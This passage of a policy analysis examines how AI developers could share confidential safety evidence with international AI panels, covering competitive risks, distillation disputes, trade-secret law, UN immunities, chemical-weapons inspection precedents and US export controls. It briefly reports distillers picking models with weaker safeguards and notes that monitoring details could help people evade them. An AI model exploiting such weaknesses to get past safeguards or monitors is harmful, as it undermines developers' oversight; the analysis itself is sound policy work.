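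A rival that saw test results on an unreleased model would learn that the model exists, what it is good at and roughly when it will come out, since companies usually run the final tests shortly before launch. The rival could then bring forward its own launch or change what it works on. Rivals can react quickly to such news. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

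Figures on a company's internal use of AI show how much AI speeds up its research. Charnock and colleagues warn that the share of computing power going to internal models could reveal research strategy, and that a list of tasks could give competitors new ideas. Disclosing a sharp rise in that share could also push competitors to automate their own research faster, which would harm others besides the company that disclosed it. But developers already publish some of these figures. Anthropic has said that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. A company that publishes such an average would find it hard to call a similar one a trade secret, though it could still object to describing how its researchers achieved the gain.

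The risk of sharing evidence about safeguards depends on whether it concerns training or monitoring. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing specific weaknesses, but that details of its monitoring systems could show people how to get past them. An honest competitor would mostly learn how to build better safeguards, while one trying to distill the developer's models would learn which safeguards to avoid. Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

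The table ranks the evidence from most to least useful to a rival. Nobody appears to have measured how fast such information loses value, so both the order and the last column are estimates.

| Evidence | What a rival gains | How fast the value fades |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning, in bulk or well chosen | Training data | Slowly, as long as the model is better than the rival's own at some tasks |
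| Detailed accounts of internal use | Ways to speed up its own research | Over months, as others find the same methods |
| Details of safeguards | Methods to copy or evade | When the developer replaces the safeguard |
| Test results on an unreleased model | Warning of a launch and hints about what to work on | Mostly on launch day |
| Averages and counts | Very little | Quickly |

### The dispute over distillation

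Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude through fake accounts, proxy services or purchased transcripts. On 8 September three US security agencies published their own advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called this extraction the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

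In June, China's state-run Global Times had answered an earlier accusation against Alibaba with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Toner told senators in April that Chinese companies clearly do distil American models, but that this is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. Anthropic published its much larger figures after she testified, so she may have underestimated the scale, but a count of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

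The American companies clearly think a lot is at stake, whoever is right about the effect. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and can demand proof of identity from customers it finds suspicious. It would be inconsistent for the company to then send the same reasoning to 40 people in 37 countries.

But none of the leaks in this dispute came from a safety assessment. The accused companies used accounts, proxies and resellers. Toner also lists a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee convicted in January 2026 of stealing files on AI chips, and hackers who took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. Outside evaluators held few secrets until recently, so their clean record is weak evidence that they can protect them. Still, Toner is right that a company should compare the added risk of sharing a secret with the risk it already runs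 by storing it.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

Governments that test models face a similar decision about sharing the results with other countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed an information-sharing scheme for the British and American AI safety institutes, which belonged to an international network of such bodies. Toner supervised the work, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

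The scheme starts by asking whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, consensus or other institutes' ability to do their work. If so, two more questions deal with the risks. Is the information sensitive or proprietary? If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security? The answers place the information in one of three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"**: the answer to both risk questions is no, and the institute shares by default. Examples are testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and lessons on how to run an institute.
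- **"Gray Area"**: at least one answer is unclear, and the institute decides case by case. Examples are capability forecasts, detailed testing methods and early research findings.
- **"High Trust"**: there is a clear yes, and the institute does not share with the network, though it might share with a close ally. Examples are model weights, training methods and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers.

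Suppose the British institute tests a model three weeks before launch and finds that it completes seven of the ten stages of a simulated cyberattack, up from three for the previous model. Before launch, that result is High Trust because it describes an unannounced product and could help a competitor or a hostile state. After launch, the model is public and anyone can test it, so Thurnherr moves the result to the Gray Area. Its sensitivity then depends mostly on the level of detail. The score alone reveals little, but the tasks and the prompts that drew out the ability could help an attacker. The score would also stay more sensitive if the institute tested a version without safety filters, because customers cannot repeat that test.

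The scheme partly reflects how much the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Thurnherr expects some answers to change if governments gain the power to demand information. A panel has no such power and publishes its conclusions, so it has at least as much reason to be careful.

Waiting until launch to disclose evidence also works poorly for a model that a company keeps for internal use, because the company may never launch it. A panel could instead agree on a fixed delay, such as 90 days after each test. That delay would matter little for an annual report, but it could make a brief on a recent incident useless.

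### What a confidentiality agreement must do

AI companies often sue over trade secrets because other intellectual property law gives them relatively little protection, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union and most US states apply similar tests.

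These measures need not be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a printing press manufacturer had given drawings of parts to suppliers under confidentiality agreements and often failed to get them back. A federal appeals court still let the manufacturer's case go to trial, because tighter control would have cost it money and slowed its work.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its rights to a trade secret if it reveals the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. The case concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency about pesticides. The Court accepted that such data could be trade secrets. But Monsanto could seek compensation for the government's use of data only if it had submitted them in the years when the law promised confidentiality. A developer should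 therefore have a signed confidentiality agreement before it sends a panel anything.

The law does not prescribe the wording of the agreement. At a minimum, the agreement must oblige the recipients to keep the information secret and use it only for the panel's assessment. It should also name the people who may see the information, explain how they must store and return it, and let the company check drafts for secrets. Every panel member who sees the information would have to sign. The duty should last as long as the information is secret, because some American courts have refused protection once an agreement expired.

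The company also has to follow its own agreement. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), Convolve had agreed to confirm in writing, within 20 days, which information it shared in meetings was confidential. It failed to do so and lost protection for that information. A developer that briefs a panel orally could easily make the same mistake.

The UN's legal immunities may make even a well-written agreement hard to enforce against a UN expert, and it is also difficult to sue a rival that ends up with the secret. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through a former xAI engineer, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses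 XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. If a secret leaked through a panel, the developer would have to make the same case against any competitor that used it.

### Which claims of competitive harm hold up

Toner argues that the information of most interest to the public overlaps very little with trade secrets. This is most convincing for summaries. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers start with four disclosures that would be useful and carry little risk:

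- which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond
- how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of their public ones
- what safeguards they apply to internal models
- what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The last of these would be almost useless to a rival. The comparison of internal and public models is riskier, because competitors could learn of a large jump in capability from even a broad answer.

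A delay would solve that problem, since the warning is worth little once the model is public. It would protect raw reasoning less, because even outdated models can be useful to a rival. When Z.ai switched to an older Claude model, it used the model mainly to grade another system's answers. A delay also doesn't do much to protect a training method that the developer still uses.

Reading on the developer's premises works well for bulky evidence. Toner recommends this arrangement for auditors, under a confidentiality agreement. It would let panel members study a thousand transcripts without taking any away, and check the company's summaries against the original records, which they could not do elsewhere. But Toner also notes that a secret about how to train a model may fit into a single sentence, which a reader could easily remember. A company can therefore reasonably remove such details first,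 and a panel would rarely need them to judge whether a safeguard works.

A company's objection to sharing evidence is strongest if the reader works for a competitor, as some members of the UN panel do. A Google DeepMind researcher who learned how OpenAI had solved a training problem would still know the solution after returning to work. OpenAI would be right to ask that someone else read the evidence.

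The objection that sharing evidence would help competitors is weakest when the evidence is merely embarrassing. A record showing that staff ignored an alert for a week might drive customers away, but it would not help a rival build a better model. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries and secure channels cannot stop a reader from finding a company's practices inadequate. Anthropic's planned terms for embedded evaluators treat unfavourable findings differently from commercial secrets. A panel could do the same by asking the developer to state, for each item it withholds, how a competitor could use it and when it would stop being useful. Technical experts could then judge whether the answer was plausible, and the panel could ask for the item again after that date.

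## Confidentiality rules and legal immunities of international organizations

When a company gives a secret to an international organisation, national courts usually lose their power over the organisation's copy. This helps the company when a plaintiff seeks the document, but leaves it with few remedies if someone at the organisation leaks it. Chemical companies have faced this trade-off since 1997, when a treaty opened their plants to international inspectors under detailed secrecy rules. The UN's AI panel probably has legal immunity but few such secrecy rules, and the *International AI Safety Report* has neither.

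### What the UN's immunity protects

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) makes the UN's archives "inviolable wherever located". This protection covers documents that the UN holds but does not own, such as incident logs a developer has shared with it. A hospital suing the developer could not force the UN to hand over those logs.

The Convention also makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. If a UN official emailed a developer's training method to a competitor by mistake, the developer could not sue the UN for the loss.

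"Experts on missions", who work for the UN without being its officials, have similar protection. Their papers are inviolable, and nobody can sue or prosecute them for what they say, write or do in the course of a mission, even after it ends. Members of the UN's AI panel probably qualify, because the International Court of Justice has read the term broadly. In 1999 it upheld the immunity of Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights investigator whom companies had sued for defamation in Malaysia over a magazine interview. The court advised that national judges must give great weight to the Secretary-General's view of whether an expert was acting for the UN.

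A panel member who carelessly repeated a secret in a working group would probably be acting for the UN, but one who sold it would not. The Secretary-General must waive an expert's immunity if it would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests, but the Secretary-General also decides whether those conditions hold.

In return for its immunity, the UN must provide some other way to settle contract disputes and other private claims. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit held that the UN remains immune even if it fails to do so. Victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic and their relatives had sued, alleging that UN peacekeepers brought the disease from Nepal in 2010 and let sewage from their base into a river. They argued that the UN had lost its immunity by offering them no way to settle their claims.

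Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position on Haiti "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) disagrees with Alston on the law but argues that the UN should still have offered the victims some remedy.

A developer has an advantage over the Haitian victims because it can negotiate before it shares any evidence. The UN's standard contracts provide for arbitration, and a developer could ask for the same in a confidentiality agreement. An arbitrator could then award damages for a leak. But the developer would have to trust the UN to pay, because a waiver of immunity never lets anyone seize the UN's assets.

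A company might not learn that its evidence had leaked. In 2019 attackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not publicly disclose the breach until The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, obtained an internal report and published the story in January 2020. Many companies would have had a legal duty to notify the people affected, but national data protection laws do not bind the UN.

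### Other organisations in American courts

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, part of the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*, gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was almost complete. American law has since changed to let people sue foreign governments over their commercial activities, and for decades courts disagreed about whether the change also applied to international organisations.

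The US Supreme Court decided in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that the International Organizations Immunities Act gives international organizations the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have today, which is not absolute. Farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat had sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over pollution from a coal plant it had financed. Perkins and Pei (2019), whose law firm had earlier argued for absolute immunity on behalf of another development bank, called the ruling a "sea change" in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*.

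The villagers still lost, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that their case was essentially about pollution in India, even though the corporation had made its lending decisions in Washington. The Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

A developer suing over a leak would have similar trouble, because it would have to show that its case was based on commercial activity with a close enough link to the United States. Writing a scientific assessment is unlikely to count as commercial, and the leak might happen outside the United States, for example in Geneva. *Jam* also does not change the protection of the organisation's documents, because the Act protects archives in a separate clause.

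The ruling did not weaken the UN's position either. Clifford Chance's *US Supreme Court says international organizations are not absolutely immune from suit* (2019) explains that the Court treated the Act as a default rule that an organisation's own charter can replace, and the UN's instruments provide for broader immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *"International organization" defined; authority of President*, a new AI body outside the UN would get even the default immunity only if the United States participated in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the president designated it by executive order. The president could later limit or withdraw that immunity.

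### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Companies that make or use enough of such a chemical report the quantities to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For chemicals in thiodiglycol's category, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making anything banned.

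The American chemical industry lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of US capacity to produce basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes one of the association's leaders as saying that senators always seemed surprised that the industry supported the treaty.

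Reputation was part of the explanation. Iraq had built its chemical arsenal in the 1980s partly with supplies from Western companies, and the industry did not want to be linked to such weapons. But trade probably mattered more. The treaty bans members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside it, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered the category that includes thiodiglycol. For a third group, exporters need a certificate from the importing country stating how it will use the chemicals. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, these restrictions would have applied to American companies' trade with members. The industry association estimated that this could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales.

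The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, suggested in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the industry was attracted by the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries like Iran. Another opponent, the National Center for Public Policy Research, warned in *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) that companies would lose confidential business information to the inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997).

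Companies had also been able to try the system before it became binding. From the late 1980s, governments and companies staged trial inspections at working chemical plants, and Britain held practice inspections at sensitive military sites. These exercises helped negotiators learn what inspectors needed to see. The US Commerce Department later tested its declaration forms with the industry, and its Bureau of Export Administration assured senators that the forms covered only what the treaty required. An AI panel could hold a similar trial with a retired model.

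Much of this bargain is missing in AI. The treaty also binds a chemical company's competitors, at least in member countries, while no treaty binds an AI developer's competitors in this way. Inspectors can often rule out the production of banned chemicals without learning how a plant makes its other products, but a panel investigating why an AI agent misbehaved may have to ask how the developer trained it.

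### How the treaty protects secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the basic rules. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. Staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about sites in that country.

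The OPCW's detailed policy (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels. The last column of the table suggests how an AI panel might use them.

| Level | Harm if it leaks | Examples from chemical plants | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspection results | Yearly incident counts |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes | Test scores of an unreleased model |
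| Highly Protected | Serious | Process flow diagrams, samples, customer lists | Raw model reasoning, training methods |

The government that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level, so a company must first persuade its own government. The definitions of the levels explicitly include harm to a commercial firm. Inspectors can usually read the most sensitive documents at the plant without taking them away.

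The treaty also lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another, under rules called "managed access" that let the host protect secrets. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to some rooms, which they pick at random. It must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid does not break the treaty. No country demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so most experience with managed access comes from exercises. An AI developer could adapt the idea by masking training details in its agents' transcripts and letting panel members choose at random which ones to read. One panel member trusted by both the developer and the panel could then check that the masked passages contained only training details.

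If a government alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. The director-general can discipline current staff, and can bar former staff from being rehired and cut their financial entitlements. After a serious breach, the director-general can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try the case. But under the Annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

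A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of the treaty's five regions, handles disputes about leaks. Only governments and the OPCW can be parties, so a company would have to persuade its government to act. The commission's recommendations are not binding, though two governments can agree in advance to accept its decision as final. The policy leaves compensation to national law.

### The American compensation law

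Congress filled this gap for American companies in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability of United States*, a company can sue the US government if an OPCW inspector's actions take its property without just compensation. The company must present evidence that, if unrebutted, would show that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took proprietary information without permission. The government then has to disprove the claim. The company must give a year's notice before suing, during which the government seeks redress by diplomatic and other means.

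If a leak cost a company $50 million, the company could therefore claim the money from the US Treasury instead of suing an immune organisation in The Hague. Other rules make leaks less likely. Congress barred the government from sending samples taken at American sites to foreign laboratories. Business secrets that the government obtains under the treaty are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*. The OPCW, other member states and congressional committees can still receive these secrets under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information*.

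This law would need changes to work for AI. Chemical companies have a strong claim to compensation because the government forces them to admit the inspectors. A developer that volunteered its evidence would find it much harder to argue that anyone had taken its property. Congress would have to cover voluntary disclosures explicitly, and it might be reluctant to insure disclosures to a panel whose appointment the United States opposed.

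### The IAEA and known breaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has similar rules. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and to limit inspection data to its board and to staff who need them. The agency can publish summaries only if its board decides to and the countries concerned agree. An additional agreement, which most countries have accepted since 1997, gives inspectors wider access but lets the host country use managed access to protect proprietary information. As at the OPCW, these rights belong to governments, not to the companies that run the plants.

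Neither organisation has kept all its confidential information secret. Journalists regularly obtain the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran, and in 2012 hackers published experts' contact details from one of its old servers. In 2025 the agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed some of the agency's highly confidential documents. That case is particularly worrying because Iran was under inspection by the agency.

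In 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. The next year, internal documents leaked from the agency's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.

None of these cases involved the theft of a company's trade secret. That is encouraging after decades of inspections, though a company that lost a secret this way might not disclose it. The attackers were mostly interested in governments. If a panel held evidence about the most capable AI models, the same intelligence services would have a reason to steal it.

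### What the AI panels have

The UN General Assembly established its panel "within the United Nations", so the protection of UN archives should cover documents that the panel's secretariat holds. The resolution does not confirm this or state that panel members are experts on missions. Both readings are reasonable, but a lawyer would want written confirmation.

The UN's general secrecy rules offer some protection. A 2002 bulletin forbids experts on mission to pass on non-public information they learn through their position, except in the normal course of their duties. For a panel member, though, those duties include discussing the evidence with 39 colleagues. Under a 2007 bulletin, the UN treats documents it receives in confidence as sensitive and classifies them at one of two levels, depending on how much a leak would damage the UN's work. The OPCW, by contrast, also considers damage to the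 company.

Enforcement of confidentiality is even weaker. Panel members cannot be UN employees, so the UN cannot punish a breach by stopping their salary or firing them, and the resolution does not provide for removing a member. An AI panel would also need an office to handle confidentiality and security, as the OPCW has, but under the resolution the Secretary-General is asked to support the panel "within existing resources".

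National freedom-of-information laws do not apply to the UN, and the UN Secretariat had no general policy on public access to information when a UN expert examined the subject in 2017. Disclosure is more likely through copies that panel members keep. If a member at a public university stored a developer's file in a work email account, someone could request it under that country's freedom-of-information law. The member would then have to persuade the university, and perhaps a court, that the UN's immunity applied.

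No treaty created the *International AI Safety Report*, so it has no immunity of its own. A document sent to the part of its secretariat inside the British government would fall under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The Act has exemptions for trade secrets and information supplied in confidence, but officials must release a trade secret if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy and no other exemption applies. An American plaintiff could also ask a Canadian court to order Mila, which has employed some of the report's staff, to hand over its copy of the document.

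Copies sent on to advisers would be even harder to protect. The British government's July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* includes officials from the US Commerce Department, the European AI Office and several national ministries. Each country's own law would determine who could see the copy its adviser received.

But a developer whose secret leaked through the report could sue, because Mila and the individual writers can sign contracts that ordinary courts enforce. The UN would therefore be safer for a developer that mainly fears lawsuits, while one more worried about a careless reader leaking its evidence might prefer the report, provided the evidence stayed with a few writers under contract.

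### What a developer's lawyer would need

Before approving a transfer of valuable secrets to the UN panel, a careful lawyer would ask the UN's legal office to confirm in writing that panel members are experts on missions and that the developer's files count as UN archives. This would take little effort, since the office would only be recording the likely reading of existing law.

The panel would need its own confidentiality policy, and could copy most of it from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The policy should classify evidence by how much a leak would harm the company, and require the company's consent before the panel publishes any of it. The OPCW can do its work while publishing very little, but a panel has to explain its conclusions, so the panel and the company should agree in advance on what kind of summary the panel may publish.

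The number of people who read confidential evidence matters as much as the wording of the confidentiality rules. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 1.5% with three readers and about 18% with 40. The General Assembly lets the panel set up working groups, so the panel could form a small one to read confidential evidence and exclude members who work for the developer's competitors.

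The secrecy agreements signed by the people who read the evidence should explicitly outlast the panel's three-year term. The developer would also want the right to report a suspected leak directly, rather than through its government as a chemical company must. The UN would have to promise to notify the developer of any breach and accept arbitration. The Secretary-General could also state publicly that deliberate leaks fall outside a member's mission, which would make it easier to sue or prosecute the person responsible.

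Even then, the company would have no guarantee of compensation like the one Congress gave the chemical industry. A lawyer might accept that risk for incident counts or a retired model's test results, but probably not for a current training method. For more sensitive records, panel members would have to read redacted files at the developer's office, and their notes would need the same protection as the files.

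## US national security limits on sharing with foreign and multilateral bodies

Showing a file to a Chinese panel member at a developer's office in San Francisco can count as an export to China. US export rules do not cover most of what an international panel needs, but company lawyers are careful because a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The US government also opposes the UN panel. That opposition has no legal force, but a company that depends on the government may treat it as binding.

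### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations apply to civilian goods, software and know-how, including many that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences under these regulations.

A developer that wants to send a document abroad first checks whether it contains "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item. An unpublished method for growing a virus is technology, but a yearly count of incidents is not, because nobody could use it to make or operate anything. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that is not technology needs no licence.

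The developer then checks whether the technology is already public. Unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on is exempt, apart from some encryption software and files for making guns. The exemption also covers a manuscript that an author intends to publish and sends to journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, including foreign ones. A developer could argue that this includes a draft summary it sends to a panel for publication, although the regulations do not mention panels.

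This exemption is hard to combine with the confidentiality agreements that developers want. Fundamental research is exempt only while the researchers intend to publish it, so results that a company decides to keep proprietary become subject to export controls again. The company could post a test report online without an export licence, but might need one to send the same report in confidence to a single Chinese scientist.

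A developer checks unpublished technology against the Commerce Control List. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which determine the countries where sending the technology requires a licence. The developer can send unlisted technology to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or to organisations on the government's restricted lists.

A company that is unsure which entry applies can ask the Bureau, but under the regulations the answer does not determine whether the rules apply at all. If the company needs a licence, the agencies involved have up to 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, about twice as long as the UN panel took to write its preliminary report.

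### Deemed exports and sanctions

Showing technology to a foreign national in the United States, or describing it aloud, is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A scientist who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals. The separate rules on arms exports are stricter and consider every citizenship a person has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

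The same principle applies abroad, so if a Russian member reads controlled technology in Geneva, that is a deemed re-export to Russia. The regulations make exceptions for an organisation's "permanent and regular" employees, but panel members serve in a personal capacity and are not UN employees.

If controlled technology appeared in a draft that the whole UN panel could read, the developer would have to satisfy the rules for all 37 countries. The panel could restrict such material to members who need no licence, but those members would mostly be from close American allies, and the others would have good reason to complain.

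Sanctions also limit sharing. The Treasury Department's rules on Iran ban the export of almost any technology to the country, listed or not. They exempt existing informational materials, and a general licence covers official UN business by the organisation's employees, contractors and grantees. It is unclear whether a panel member would count as any of these. Sharing with an Iranian member who lived in Paris would be easier than sharing with one in Tehran, because for unlisted technology the developer would mainly have to make sure that it was not destined for Iran.

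The panel's Russian member works at Sberbank, which the Treasury put under blocking sanctions in 2022. A careful lawyer would refuse to send a developer's evidence to a Sberbank email address, even though the developer would be giving it to the member and not to the bank.

### Controls on AI models

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The requirement for weights applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO.

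Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's control on model weights never took effect, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the August 2026 version still had a section on model weights. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which introduced new controls on chips and remote computing. The weights control would hardly have affected a panel even if it had taken effect, because a test report contains no weights.

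On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the letter, the department cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, writes Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

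The department authorised release to some trusted partners, then dropped the requirement on 30 June. Its second letter also explicitly lifted the requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The legal theory behind the June order was doubtful. Someone who queries a model over the internet never receives its weights or source code, so it is unclear what the company has exported. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, leaving that question unresolved. A developer may now let foreign panel members query these models without an export licence, at least outside sanctioned countries, but another letter could end that immediately.

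A written report would be harder to restrict this way. A report in plain English is clearly speech, while it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel even held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

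### A biology and cyber report under the rules

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and wants to email the full report to panel members in Beijing, Moscow and Tehran. The table shows how the export rules would probably apply. The sanctions on Iran would also apply, even to most unpublished technology that needs no export licence.

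| Part of the report | Export licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the developer's public safety documentation | No | They are already published |
| Scores, number of runs, and how novices did with and without the model | Almost certainly not | Nobody could make a weapon or attack a computer with them |
| General description of the safeguards | Probably not | It is unlikely to match an entry on the control list |
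| A new method for producing a dangerous pathogen | Yes, if the pathogen is listed | The list covers technology for producing certain viruses, bacteria and toxins |
| Unpublished techniques for writing software that breaks into computers | Very probably | The list covers technology for developing "intrusion software" |
| Instructions that the model assembled from published papers | Unclear | Each fact is public, but the combination may not be |

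The cyber entry exempts telling people about a vulnerability so that they can fix it. A developer could use this exemption to warn a hospital or a software company in another country, but probably not to inform a panel, because a panel would not be fixing the software.

The last row is the most difficult. A model might take steps from 20 published papers, put them in the right order and correct an error in one of them. The developer could argue that all of this was already public. Officials could reply that choosing and correcting the steps was the hard part, and that nobody had published the result. A finding that novices did much better with the model's help would support the officials' argument. The transcripts a panel would most want to see are therefore the most likely to need a licence, while transcripts in which the model gave no useful help would be easier to share but less informative.

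A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by splitting the report. It would send the panel the scores, an outline of the methods and the conclusions, and keep the transcripts in an annex at the company. Letting panel members read the annex on site would not remove the need for a licence, but it could make some cases easier. For example, the broad licence requirements that the United States imposed on Russia from 2022 do not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, although older controls on biological and cyber technology still do.

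The government could also exempt the panels. A licence exception already lets exporters send certain items to the International Atomic Energy Agency for official use, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for inspections. The Commerce Department could add a similar exception for named AI panels, limited to test results and excluding instructions for weapons. But the United States belongs to both organisations and supports their inspections, whereas it voted against the UN panel.

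### Classification and secrecy orders

Under the executive order on classification, the US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that comes from work done by or for it, so it cannot classify a company's finding just because the finding is dangerous. A developer that finds a software flaw on its own can usually discuss it, subject to the export rules. If the developer finds the same flaw while working on a contract for an intelligence agency, the finding may be classified, and giving it to a panel could be a crime. Results that a government tester returns to the company could also be classified.

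Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design no matter who produced it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. An AI model that assembled a plausible design from public facts would raise the same problem, so a panel should not ask for transcripts of tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge.

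Secrecy orders come from a different law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and apply to patent applications. If publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can forbid the inventor to disclose it. In 1978 it imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order after protests. This law would matter for a developer's test report only if the company tried to patent something the report described.

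In the early 1980s, after disputes like Davida's, an academic study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication. The export regulations allow for this kind of review, because research still counts as intended for publication if its authors follow the government's conditions when releasing it. A developer could ask officials to clear a summary before it went to a panel. This would reduce the legal risk but let the US government decide what the panel saw. The panel should therefore tell its readers which evidence officials had cleared.

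### The pause in cryptography research

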